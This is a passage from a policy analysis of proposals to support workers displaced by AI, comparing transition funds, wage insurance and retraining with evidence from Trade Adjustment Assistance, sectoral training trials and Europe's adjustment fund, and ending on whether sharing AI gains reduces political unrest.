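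Warner also wants to reach workers before they lose their jobs. The insurer could apply for a grant to retrain the supervisor as, say, a fraud investigator. It would have to identify the workers it plans to help, explain how AI is changing their jobs, and sign an agreement with the Secretary of Labor. The agreement would set targets for keeping or moving staff and pay standards for those who move. If the insurer broke the agreement, the government could recover the money. The insurer might, however, use the grant for retraining it would have paid for anyway. The bill requires grants to add to existing spending, but officials would struggle to find out what the insurer would have spent without one.

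Each year, a National Workforce Transition Board would publish an assessment of AI's effects on work and recommend how to spend the fund. A third of its appointed members would represent business, a third labour, and a third government, local workforce boards and colleges. The Secretary of Labor would head the board, appoint those members after consulting two other cabinet secretaries, and receive the board's advice. A secretary who did not want warnings of an AI jobs crisis could therefore appoint members who were unlikely to give them.

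### Money that could run down

The fund's money would come from ending a tax break called bonus depreciation for new AI data centres. A company that buys $100 billion of computer equipment can now deduct the whole cost from its taxable profits in the first year, which saves it $21 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Without the break, it would spread the deductions over six tax years, starting with 20% in the first. That would save it $4.2 billion in the first year, so the government would collect $16.8 billion more that year. But the company would get the $16.8 billion back in later years as it deducted the remaining $80 billion.

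Every year, Warner's bill would transfer to the fund the extra revenue the change had produced in the previous 12 months. The table shows what happens if companies install $100 billion of such equipment every year and have enough profit to use all their deductions.

| Year | Extra tax on new equipment | Less tax on equipment from earlier years | Left for the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.8 billion | – | $16.8 billion |
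| 2 | $16.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 3 | $16.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 4 | $16.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 5 | $16.8 billion | $15.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

For a million displaced workers, that would be $16,800 each from the first year's revenue and about $1,200 each from the fifth year's. If data centre investment grew by 30% a year, the annual amount would instead stay between about $15 billion and $21 billion. The fund's income therefore depends on how fast companies are building data centres, which may have little to do with how many people need help.

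The whole programme, including the transfers, would end after five years. The Secretary of Labor would have to report to Congress by late in the fifth year on whether to extend it. The time limit is reasonable for an experiment, but it would leave the supervisor without help if her insurer adopted AI in year six.

### A fund with no fixed source of money

Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America* proposes a larger and much less detailed AI Horizon Fund. He suggests that leading AI companies could pay into it according to their use of power, water and land, their profits from AI advertising tools, or their "AI-based revenue windfalls". A charge on electricity could raise money within a year or so, while a charge on windfalls might raise nothing for decades, as a windfall clause might. Kelly presents the list as a starting point for discussion and sets no rates.

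The fund would pay for apprenticeships, community college courses and an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance. The supervisor would get earlier warning of the layoff and more time to decide what to do next. The proposal has no benefit formula, so the amount she would receive is unknown. The fund would also invest in clean power and water systems, which would compete with worker support for money.

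Its main advantage over Warner's fund is that the spending would be mandatory, so it would continue without a vote each year. Warner's fund could spend only what Congress approved in appropriations bills, so data centre owners could pay more tax for a year while a budget dispute left the money unspent.

### A new job at lower pay

After nine months, the supervisor takes the $55,000 job. Unemployment insurance ends at that point, although she is still $25,000 a year worse off. The economist Robert Litan has worked on this problem for decades. Most recently, Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, set out a scheme and its costs in autumn 2026. An older plan that Litan co-wrote in 2005, the Brookings proposal on offshoring, shows how insurance against lower pay can work. Its formula, which is not the one in the 2026 plan, is

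yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay), up to $10,000, for up to two years

Half of the supervisor's loss is $12,500, so she hits the limit and receives $10,000. Her income rises from $55,000 to $65,000 before tax.

| Old pay | New pay | Half the loss | Yearly payment | Share of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $32,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| $80,000 | $55,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 | 40% |
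| $150,000 | $75,000 | $37,500 | $10,000 | 13% |

The limit matters more for AI than it did for factory closures, because AI threatens many well-paid office jobs. If the limit had risen with consumer prices since 2005, it would be about $17,000 today, and the supervisor would receive the full $12,500. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) acknowledges that such a scheme offers little to people who move in and out of low-wage jobs, because they have less pay to lose.

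Her total also depends on when the two years begin. If they start with the new job, she collects $20,000. If they start on the day of the layoff, her nine months of searching and retraining leave only 15 months of payments, or $12,500. Starting at the layoff rewards workers for going back to work quickly, but it leaves less for those who retrain first.

Brookings argued that wage insurance would get people back to work sooner and encourage them to look in new fields, where they could learn on the job. The insurance does this partly by making a bad offer easier to accept. Suppose she could find a $65,000 job by searching for another two months. With the insurance, the $55,000 job brings in $65,000 a year and the $65,000 job brings in $72,500, so waiting for the better job would gain her $7,500 a year instead of $10,000. That is fine if the better job was never likely to appear, but if it was,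 the insurance may have led her to accept a lower salary that will last much longer than the payments.

If she gets a 3% raise every year, she will need almost 13 years to get back to $80,000, which will buy less by then. The insurance helps her adjust, but it doesn't make up for the lost career.

The older plan would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, enough for 350,000 people at the maximum payment. To fund wage insurance, Brookings suggests a small addition to the federal unemployment tax that employers pay. Spread over 140 million workers, $3.5 billion is $25 each a year. The cost would be several times higher in a severe recession, and AI could keep it high for longer. But if AI leaves very few jobs to move into, wage insurance would cost little and help few displaced workers, because it pays only people who have found work.

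The table compares what the supervisor could expect from each design.

| | Warner | Wyden's bill | Kelly | Brookings, 2005 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must technology have caused the job loss? | No | Only for Transition Wages | Undecided | No |
| Cash while out of work | Pilots only | Yes | Yes, amount undecided | No |
| Training | Accounts, courses and employer grants | Income during training, with a tuition pilot | Apprenticeships and courses | On the job, with the new employer |
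| Payment if the new job pays less | Pilots only | None announced | None proposed | Up to $10,000 a year |
| End of support | Whole programme ends after five years | 26 extra weeks or up to two years | Undecided | Two years |

### Help for AI displacement or for any job loss

Limiting help to people displaced by AI would require proof that AI caused each job loss, which would lead to errors and delays. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* supports general help for the practical reason that nobody knows yet which workers AI will affect.

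Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes one targeted programme and one universal one. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A Digital Dividend, paid for by a tax on the digital sector, would give everyone a small amount of cash that could grow if jobs became permanently scarce. Having both is sensible when we don't know whether the shock will be temporary. However, even a small payment to every adult is expensive, and the insurance would need a way to determine whether AI caused a worker's job loss.

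A third approach is to aim the money at people who would struggle to recover. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 37.1 million American workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them work in occupations where people are, on average, well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million have little capacity to adapt. If AI displaced all the exposed workers at the same rate and a fund paid each displaced worker the same amount, about 71% of the money would go to the first group and 16% to the second.

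These figures are averages, so a fund shouldn't use them to turn individuals away. The claims supervisor might work in an occupation whose workers usually cope well but be 58 with no savings. The figures would be more useful for deciding where to send career advisers or which local offices need more money.

The eligibility rules in Warner's bill would direct training money towards the occupations and places most exposed to AI, but the bill leaves basic income support to the states.

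### People with no job to lose

Almost every design has trouble covering recent graduates. Most of them can't claim unemployment insurance because they haven't worked long enough, The New York Times reports. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, points out that the system also excludes most people who return to work after a break, such as parents. Wage insurance doesn't help either group, because it covers a drop in pay and they have no recent salary to measure the drop from.

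A flat payment avoids this problem. Wyden's bill includes a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers, and it could help graduates if the rules admit them. The government wouldn't need to work out which job they had lost to AI, but it would need to check that they were looking for work and set the amount low enough that a student didn't gain by registering as unemployed.

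Warner's bill gives priority to recent graduates and entry-level workers where hiring is falling, which is unusual and welcome. It would offer them training, but recent graduates may not want another course so soon after finishing a degree. Paid apprenticeships or grants to employers who hire beginners would probably help more.

Unemployment insurance normally excludes workers who quit. If the insurance company kept the supervisor but halved her hours, she might quit to look for a better job and lose her claim to benefits. Warner's priority groups include workers whose hours or earnings have fallen, so she could at least get training. Paying benefits to everyone who quits would be expensive, but a fund could cover people who leave after a large cut in hours or pay.

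Some proposals would offer work instead of benefits. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job, perhaps with the census or an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. Casar wants to use taxes on AI to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. A public job would suit a graduate with no experience better than it would suit the supervisor, who might spend a year on census work and still have the same outdated skills. A million jobs at $60,000 each would also cost $60 billion a year, which would require a 20% tax if AI companies' taxable sales were $300 billion.

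### A separate fund or general revenue

A dedicated fund makes it harder for Congress to spend the money on something else and lets voters see what an AI tax pays for. In a poll from the Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*, 58% of voters said the top priority should be new jobs and basic needs such as healthcare for displaced workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The question combines jobs with healthcare, so the poll doesn't show which voters would choose if there wasn't enough money for both.

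An AI tax can raise less than the fund needs. Casar would deal with this by adjusting the tax, and cites the fee that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor households. The government resets that fee every quarter to raise the amount it needs. But the fee pays for a fairly predictable service. If unemployment doubled in a year, an AI tax would have to rise just as fast, possibly while AI companies were losing money.

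General revenue is more flexible because the government can borrow. Unemployment insurance already combines the two approaches. Employers pay a dedicated tax, and when a state's fund runs out, the state borrows from the federal government to keep paying benefits. A transition fund could do the same, using an AI levy in normal years and federal loans in bad ones. Warner's bill lets the Treasury invest the fund's spare money in government bonds but doesn't let the fund borrow.

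Private donors can't fill a gap of this size. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* describes Raise Us, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched in 2026 with a $500 million fund for workers affected by AI. Divided among a million displaced workers, the fund would provide $500 each, so it makes more sense to use such money to test ideas than to pay people's rent.

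### Could the old systems deliver it?

Equitable Growth would rely more than Warner or Kelly on repairing programmes that already exist. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, the think tank argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers today. Repairs would help even if the AI shock never comes, because people will still lose jobs in ordinary recessions. They could also be quicker, because a new fund like Warner's has to appoint a board and write rules, and would probably wait about a year for its first transfer.

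But the existing system needs a lot of repair. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. Some people don't qualify, and others who do can't get through the paperwork. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that a separate programme for workers displaced by trade also failed to reach many of them. So a new fund won't reliably avoid bad administration, particularly if it uses the same local offices.

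During the pandemic in 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, partly because many states couldn't quickly program their computers to pay a supplement that varied with each person's old pay. Many low-paid workers therefore received more than they had earned in their jobs. Wage insurance is even harder to run because the office has to track a worker's pay after she starts a new job. Most states' wage records show only how much each employer paid her in a quarter. If the supervisor's quarterly pay drops from $20,000 to $13,750, the office can't tell whether she took a lower-paid job or chose to work fewer hours.

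Warner's bill would give states grants to record job titles, hours and work locations. The programme might expire before every state had finished, but the records would still be worth collecting because any later scheme that pays people according to their lost wages will need them.

Better records won't help if a state keeps its benefits low on purpose. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would set a national baseline for unemployment benefits, add federal wage insurance and rebuild the job centres. A baseline would help the supervisor far more than a new computer system would, since Florida could process her claim efficiently and still pay her only $275 a week.

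*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes putting unions in charge of unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also give workers a reason to have contact with a union. Unions may know more than a state office about which employers are hiring and which courses are worth taking. But Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that membership is lowest in the jobs most exposed to AI. Someone in the supervisor's position probably has no union to go to, and would still depend on the state of Florida until unions built offices and expertise in industries where they barely exist.

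## What past programmes for displaced workers achieved

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports, and let it lapse in 2022. Much like the bills of 2026, it offered training, extra income during the training, and money for job searches and moving. Later versions added wage insurance for older workers. Economists have had decades to study its effects on employment and pay.

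### Did retraining pay off?

The two best-known evaluations disagree. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), prepared for the Department of Labor, compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Both groups came from the same local areas in 26 states and lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. The study followed them for four years.

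| | Participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Received training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education or training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a credential | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in year four | 33 | 35 |
| Earnings in year four | about $3,300 lower | – |

The programme greatly increased the number of people in classroom training, but after four years participants still earned less than people who had mostly gone straight back to work. Only 37% of those who trained for an occupation found work in it. The evaluation estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, according to Equitable Growth.

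Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result by making use of luck. When a group of laid-off workers applied, the Department of Labor gave their case to an investigator, who decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved many more cases than others. Suppose one investigator approves 80% of cases and another approves 60% of very similar ones. If the first investigator's workers earn an average of $10,000 more over the next ten years, the extra approvals probably explain it, and the gain per extra approval is

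$10,000 ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = $50,000

The numbers in this example are invented, but Hyman found a similar gain in the records of some 300,000 workers. Those who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but were about $50,000 ahead in total after ten years. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, approved workers were also about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

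One reason for the disagreement is the choice of comparison group. People who expect to find a good job soon have little reason to start a year-long course, so those who enrol may have worse prospects in ways that don't show up in the data. Schochet and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their results changed when they compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, and the programme then seemed to raise employment by the end of the fourth year, though not earnings.

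Timing matters too. Someone who lost a job in 2006 and trained for two years returned to the job market during the Great Recession, while people who skipped the training had often found work before it began. A four-year follow-up was also too short to show much of the benefit of a two-year course. Hyman had 20 years of data and could follow workers for ten years after they applied.

Hyman's method gives the more convincing estimate of what the programme caused, though it mainly applies to borderline cases that another investigator might have decided differently. But even Hyman's results don't make retraining look like a great investment. The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, which Hyman attributes to skills going out of date. The gain faded only in states with short training courses. Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended benefits about $15,000, so the government spent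 about $50,000 on a worker who used both for two years, roughly as much as the average worker gained. Hyman estimates an annual return of 0% to 9.1% and considers this a lower bound.

### Most displaced workers got no help

Few people received the training, however much it was worth. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

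The main obstacle was proving that trade caused the job loss. In the programme's first six years, the government received 26 applications and approved none. The approval rate rose to 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% over the next two years after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach. Workers who qualified often waited months or years for help. The law barely changed between some of these swings, so a fund that requires proof of AI's role could have generous terms and still pay almost nobody.

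Equitable Growth suggests that workers in high-risk occupations should qualify for help automatically when they lose their jobs, and that officials should have a fixed number of days to approve it. It also describes a more flexible model from the 1960s, when unions and employers negotiated "automation funds" for workers replaced by machines. These funds reduced the harm to workers but did not fully repair it. The fund at the meatpacking company Armour did badly at first, but its managers learned from this and combined retraining with help to move.

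### Wage insurance

The evidence for wage insurance is more encouraging, though it comes mostly from one programme. Workers aged 50 or over who were displaced by trade could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to compare people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under.

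Age 50 is an awkward cut-off because disability benefits also become easier to claim then, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers looked at workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected. Those workers also had easier access to disability benefits at 50, but they couldn't get wage insurance.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young to qualify. The difference faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned about $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments. This was a gain of about 26% over the $68,630 that the younger workers earned. Nearly all of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner.

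Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that wage insurance led to lower pay in people's new jobs, although it can tempt them to accept worse ones. They also found no difference in the age or size of the employer or in how long the first new job lasted. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so going back sooner can make up for being less choosy. Wage insurance didn't encourage people to switch industries, though its supporters had hoped it would.

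The programme also seems to have paid for itself:

| Per eligible worker | |
|---|---|
| Insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| Extra tax and lower unemployment benefits | $10,818 |
| Net saving to the government | $7,699 |

Slightly over half of the $10,818 came from spending less on unemployment benefits, which trade-displaced workers could draw for much longer than other unemployed people. Florida stops paying after 12 weeks, so it would save little on someone who would otherwise have spent a year out of work. Even so, the extra tax revenue alone would probably cover the cost of the insurance.

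An $18,000 gain is surprisingly large for an average payment of less than $3,000. The researchers' standard model of job search predicted that wage insurance would bring people back to work about a month and a half sooner. This is within the margin of error of the three months they measured, but suggests the true effect could be smaller. The programme was also too small to affect the wider labour market much.

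Trials in Canada and Germany produced weaker results:

| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pay gap covered | Up to 50% for two years | 75% for two years | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second |
| Main barrier | The government had to agree that trade caused the layoffs | Workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks | Workers had to apply before starting the new job |
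| Effect on employment | Large for two years | Modest | Too uncertain to tell |

Hyman, Kovak and Leive attribute the poor results in Canada and Germany to the schemes' rules and low take-up. Over 40% of the eligible Americans who went back to work would have missed the Canadian scheme's 26-week deadline. In Germany, telling people about the scheme made them more aware of it but hardly increased the number who used it. Their explanation is plausible, but the Canadian and German evaluations were too imprecise to show whether simpler schemes would have worked.

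*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance is probably the better choice for a 55-year-old with few working years left to benefit from a course.

### Training with and without an employer in mind

A large randomised trial tested the government's general training programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, which paid for job centres and courses across America, but it produced surprisingly little evidence about training. According to the Department of Labor, researchers in 28 randomly selected local areas assigned people by lottery to one of three groups. The first could use only the basic services open to everyone, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get all of that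 plus funding for training.

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016) reports that help from staff had raised quarterly earnings by about $600, or 17%, after 15 months. A summary accompanying the earlier report by D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015) puts the gain over the whole follow-up period at $3,300 to $7,100 per person, depending on the data source.

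The results for training were inconclusive. The Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) explains that the share of people who trained differed too little between the groups. Suppose 40% of the group with training funds took a course, and 30% of the group without them paid for one some other way. If a course raises a trainee's yearly earnings by $2,000, the groups' average earnings differ by only $200, which is easy to miss. The evidence leaned towards no benefit within 30 months. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, argues that the study was not designed to determine whether vocational training works.

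Programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry, using courses that local employers help plan, have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34% after training. The gains came from moving people into better-paid occupations and industries.

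WorkAdvance tested this approach with four training providers and 2,564 people, according to MDRC's *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy*. PR Newswire's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings* reports that second-year earnings rose by more than $3,700, or 26%, at Per Scholas, the most experienced provider. Gains were smaller at two providers new to the approach but grew as those providers gained experience. At the fourth, St. Nicks Alliance, earnings had not risen by the second year.

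Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) now covers ten years of results from a programme that gave people in the Bronx 15 weeks of training for jobs such as help desk technician. The programme cost $5,754 per person and raised total earnings by about $42,000 over the decade. Other programmes of this kind have also done well. Arnold Ventures (2026) reports a large gain from Year Up, which spends a year preparing young adults for office careers. Arnold Ventures has also summarised a trial of Project QUEST, which supports people training for health care.

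| Programme | People in the trial | Field | Gain in yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | 700 | Information technology | $5,466 in year eight, but only $1,971 in year ten |
| Year Up | 2,544 | Information technology and finance | $8,251 in year seven |
| Project QUEST | 410 | Health care | $5,596 in year six, as reported by participants |

The gain at Per Scholas in year ten was not statistically significant, so it may have faded or the study may have been too small to detect it. Per Scholas also screened its applicants, turning away those who seemed unlikely to finish the course and those who could easily find a job without it. Its trainees were 31 on average. Most were unemployed, and the rest earned low wages. Nobody knows whether the same course would help a 50-year-old claims supervisor who used to earn $80,000, or whether providers could keep up the quality with a hundred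 times as many students.

### Longer unemployment benefits

During the Great Recession, Congress let people in the worst-hit states claim benefits for up to 99 weeks instead of the usual 26. Critics feared that this would discourage people from looking for work. The evidence is hard to interpret because states extended benefits when jobs were already scarce, so long benefits and high unemployment would have occurred together even if the longer benefits had no effect.

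Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis used errors in early estimates of state unemployment rates to measure the effect of longer unemployment benefits. These estimates determined whether a state extended benefits, so some states paid them for longer only because the early figure, later corrected, was too high. The economists compared these states with others that had the same true unemployment rate. They concluded that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than half a million people at the time. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found a much larger effect, so economists haven't fully settled the question.

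Unemployment benefits helped families pay for things they needed. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found in bank records that households cut their spending by about 12% when the benefits ran out, even though they could predict the date. For a family that spends $3,000 a month, that is $360 less for food, medicine and other bills.

Ganong and other colleagues found that the extra $600 a week in benefits during the pandemic had a large effect on spending but only a small one on how quickly people found work. This tested higher benefits more than longer ones, at a time when many workplaces were closed. Anthropic reviewed the research on both periods and concludes that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. That seems right when there are few vacancies, which is also when an AI transition fund would be most likely to extend benefits.

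### Europe's fund for mass layoffs

The European Union has had a standing fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, since 2007. A national government can apply after a large round of layoffs, and the fund pays at least 60% of the cost of retraining, career advice and allowances. The minimum was usually 1,000 layoffs at first and is now 200. Since 2021 the fund has covered layoffs from any major restructuring, including automation, so governments don't have to show that trade was the cause.

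The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund is small and slow. By 2023 it had offered help to about 170,000 workers in 16 years, at roughly €4,000 each, in a union with around 200 million workers. In 2013 the European Court of Auditors found that the money took about nine months on average to arrive after a government applied. Governments could start helping people sooner only if they could cover the costs themselves until then. The auditors also found that about a third of the money went on income support that national governments would have paid anyway.

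About half the participants in the early years had found work by the end of their programmes, and about 60% had in later years. Those figures don't show how many would have found work without help. A rate of 60% might be disappointing in a town where a new factory has just opened, but excellent in one that has lost its only large employer.

The fund becomes available only after a large layoff, and for workers displaced by AI this is a bigger weakness than the delays. If an insurer cut jobs only by not replacing people who left, the fund would never become available.

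### When there is no growing sector to move to

Nearly all these programmes helped people move from a shrinking part of the economy to a stable or growing one. A laid-off factory worker could train as a nurse because hospitals were short of nurses. If AI reduces demand in many occupations at once, retraining may change who gets a job without changing how many jobs there are.

Suppose 150 people are looking for work and employers have 100 vacancies. Each person has a 67% chance of getting a job. Now 50 of them take a course that makes them every employer's first choice. All 50 find work, and the other 100 compete for the remaining 50 jobs, so their chance drops to 50%. An evaluation that compares the two groups would find that training raised employment by 50 percentage points, even though 100 people have jobs, the same number as without the course.

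In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied from area to area the share of young jobseekers who got help finding work. Part of the gain for those who got help came at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. Wage insurance could have the same problem. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that their cost estimates apply to a small programme, and that employers and workers would probably behave differently if far more people could claim it.

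*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on AI itself. It compares people who took publicly funded retraining courses between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who got only help with their job search. Many of those in AI-exposed occupations had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Before 2020, training raised exposed workers' earnings by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–2024, the gain had risen to about $3,000 a quarter, mainly because more of them moved into occupations that AI affects less.

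This is good news for now, but the study leaves out some of the people who matter most. In their first version, from August 2025, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, so anyone who finished a course and found no work was missing. They also found the largest gains in the years when employers were struggling most to hire, whereas a transition fund would face the opposite conditions in a severe AI shock. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, by David Card and colleagues, suggested that such programmes do better in weak labour markets, but those were mostly ordinary downturns followed by recoveries.

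In the first version, trainees from exposed occupations who aimed for other AI-intensive work still gained, but 29% less than those who trained for something more general, or about $1,040 a quarter. However, if AI displaces millions of office workers and they all train for jobs that use less AI, such as electrician or care worker, pay in those jobs will probably fall unless demand for them grows just as fast.

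Even successful courses may need replacing. Per Scholas got its results by training people for help desks, and AI can now answer many help-desk questions. Asking employers what they need could still work, but the subject taught would have to change, perhaps several times during one person's career. In Hyman's study of trade assistance, workers gave up about $10,000 during training and gained about $60,000 afterwards, which left them $50,000 ahead. If new skills lost their value twice as fast, workers would gain about $30,000 and end up only $20,000 ahead, at the same cost to the government.

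Income support depends less on whether another industry is growing, because workers can use it to pay the rent either way. But it gets expensive if the jobs never come back. Anthropic accepts that if AI replaces human labour across most of the economy, retraining and help with moving between jobs may not be enough to restore full employment. In that case, it would support rules that slow displacement, provided they applied to every company.

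A transition fund could guard against some of these problems by checking for vacancies before it pays for courses. It could also use a lottery to choose which areas get the training a year early, then compare total employment in those areas with the rest, instead of comparing trainees with everyone else. This would show whether the courses were adding jobs or only changing who got them, while there was still time to move the money into income support.

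## Does sharing the gains keep societies stable?

Supporters of the windfall clause claim that it would make the arrival of advanced AI safer for everyone, as well as helping the people who receive the money. O’Keefe and colleagues describe the payments as a possible "unemployability insurance" for people whose skills no employer wants any more. They think that people who keep their standard of living are less likely to react in ways that destabilise society. Their argument depends on four claims:

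- AI displaces workers, and many of them suffer hardship.
- Hardship leads to political backlash or unrest.
- Backlash leads governments to make worse decisions about AI.
- Payments promised in advance prevent much of the backlash.

The claim about hardship has the best support, since displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income. The other claims are less certain, and the uncertainty adds up. Suppose mass displacement has a 50% chance of causing a serious backlash, a serious backlash has a 40% chance of leading to bad decisions about AI, and payments prevent a quarter of the backlashes. The payments then lower the chance of bad decisions from 20% to 15%. That reduction would be well worth having if the decisions concerned a catastrophe, but it is much less than O'Keefe and colleagues claim in their full report, which says payments would "eliminate a potential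 catalyst" for drastic political pressure. In the shorter conference version, they claim only that payments would "decrease the risk", which is easier to defend.

They also accept that cases in which a company earns a windfall might account for only a small part of the expected turbulence. Even after a windfall, the payments have to be large enough to matter. The $251 billion owed on profits of $2.4 trillion would be only about $31 for each person in the world, which is too little to work as insurance, but about $25,000 for each of 10 million displaced workers, which could be enough.

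Part of the argument for windfall clauses doesn't depend on the money being paid. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies and the public to settle the terms while economic circumstances are "calm", before some people are much richer and others are resentful. They quote Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who fear that in a turbulent period governments would rush through bad regulation, good regulation would fall behind the technology, and international agreements would weaken. People also find it easier to agree on fair terms when they don't know who will gain. Who would gain was less clear in 2020 than it is now, when the leading developers are worth around a trillion dollars each and their shareholders have a good idea whether they would be paying or receiving.

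### From lost jobs to angry voters

The best-studied precedent is competition from Chinese imports. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American congressional districts by how heavily local industries competed with those imports. They counted only import growth that came from China's increasing ability to export, so that changes in American demand wouldn't distort the results. They then compared a district more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter.

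Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the heavily exposed district. Donations from left-wing donors grew about 35% more there and those from right-wing donors about 23% more, while donations from moderates showed no clear difference. Mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and areas where white people were a minority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost the most seats.

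The shift in votes was much smaller than the shift in seats. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about 0.9 points more in heavily exposed counties. Even so, Autor and colleagues calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency. This assumes that imports affected the election only by changing local votes.

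Their method is good at showing that harder-hit places changed differently from others, but it can't show how much the whole country changed. The 11.8-point result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. They call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

Robots are a closer comparison with AI. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs someone with a similar background would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. Measuring exposure by current jobs would have missed people such as a former welder who now works in a warehouse because a robot took over the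 welding.

According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, highly exposed people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people with low exposure, when average support for those parties was only about 5%. Exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The researchers allowed for other known reasons for supporting the radical right, such as hostility to immigration and fear of losing status. Still, their measure predicts exposure partly from a person's background, so it may also reflect other differences between people with different backgrounds.

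AI might provoke a weaker reaction than imports did. Autor and colleagues point out that imports did most of their damage in factory towns, while new technology has also affected wealthy cities full of professionals. If job losses are spread thinly over many cities, people in any one place have less reason to revolt. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, also found that American voters punished presidents much more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost to other causes. In a press release about the study, *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), Margalit attributes this to voters having a foreign "villain" to blame. Voters might also blame AI companies, which are mostly American but are few, famous and visibly rich.

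Voting for a different party is a normal part of democracy, but the stability argument is also about unrest. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008.

| Government spending that year | Average incidents per country |
|---|---|
| Increased | Fewer than 1.4 |
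| Cut by more than 3% of GDP | 2.7 |
| Cut by 5% of GDP or more | About 4 |

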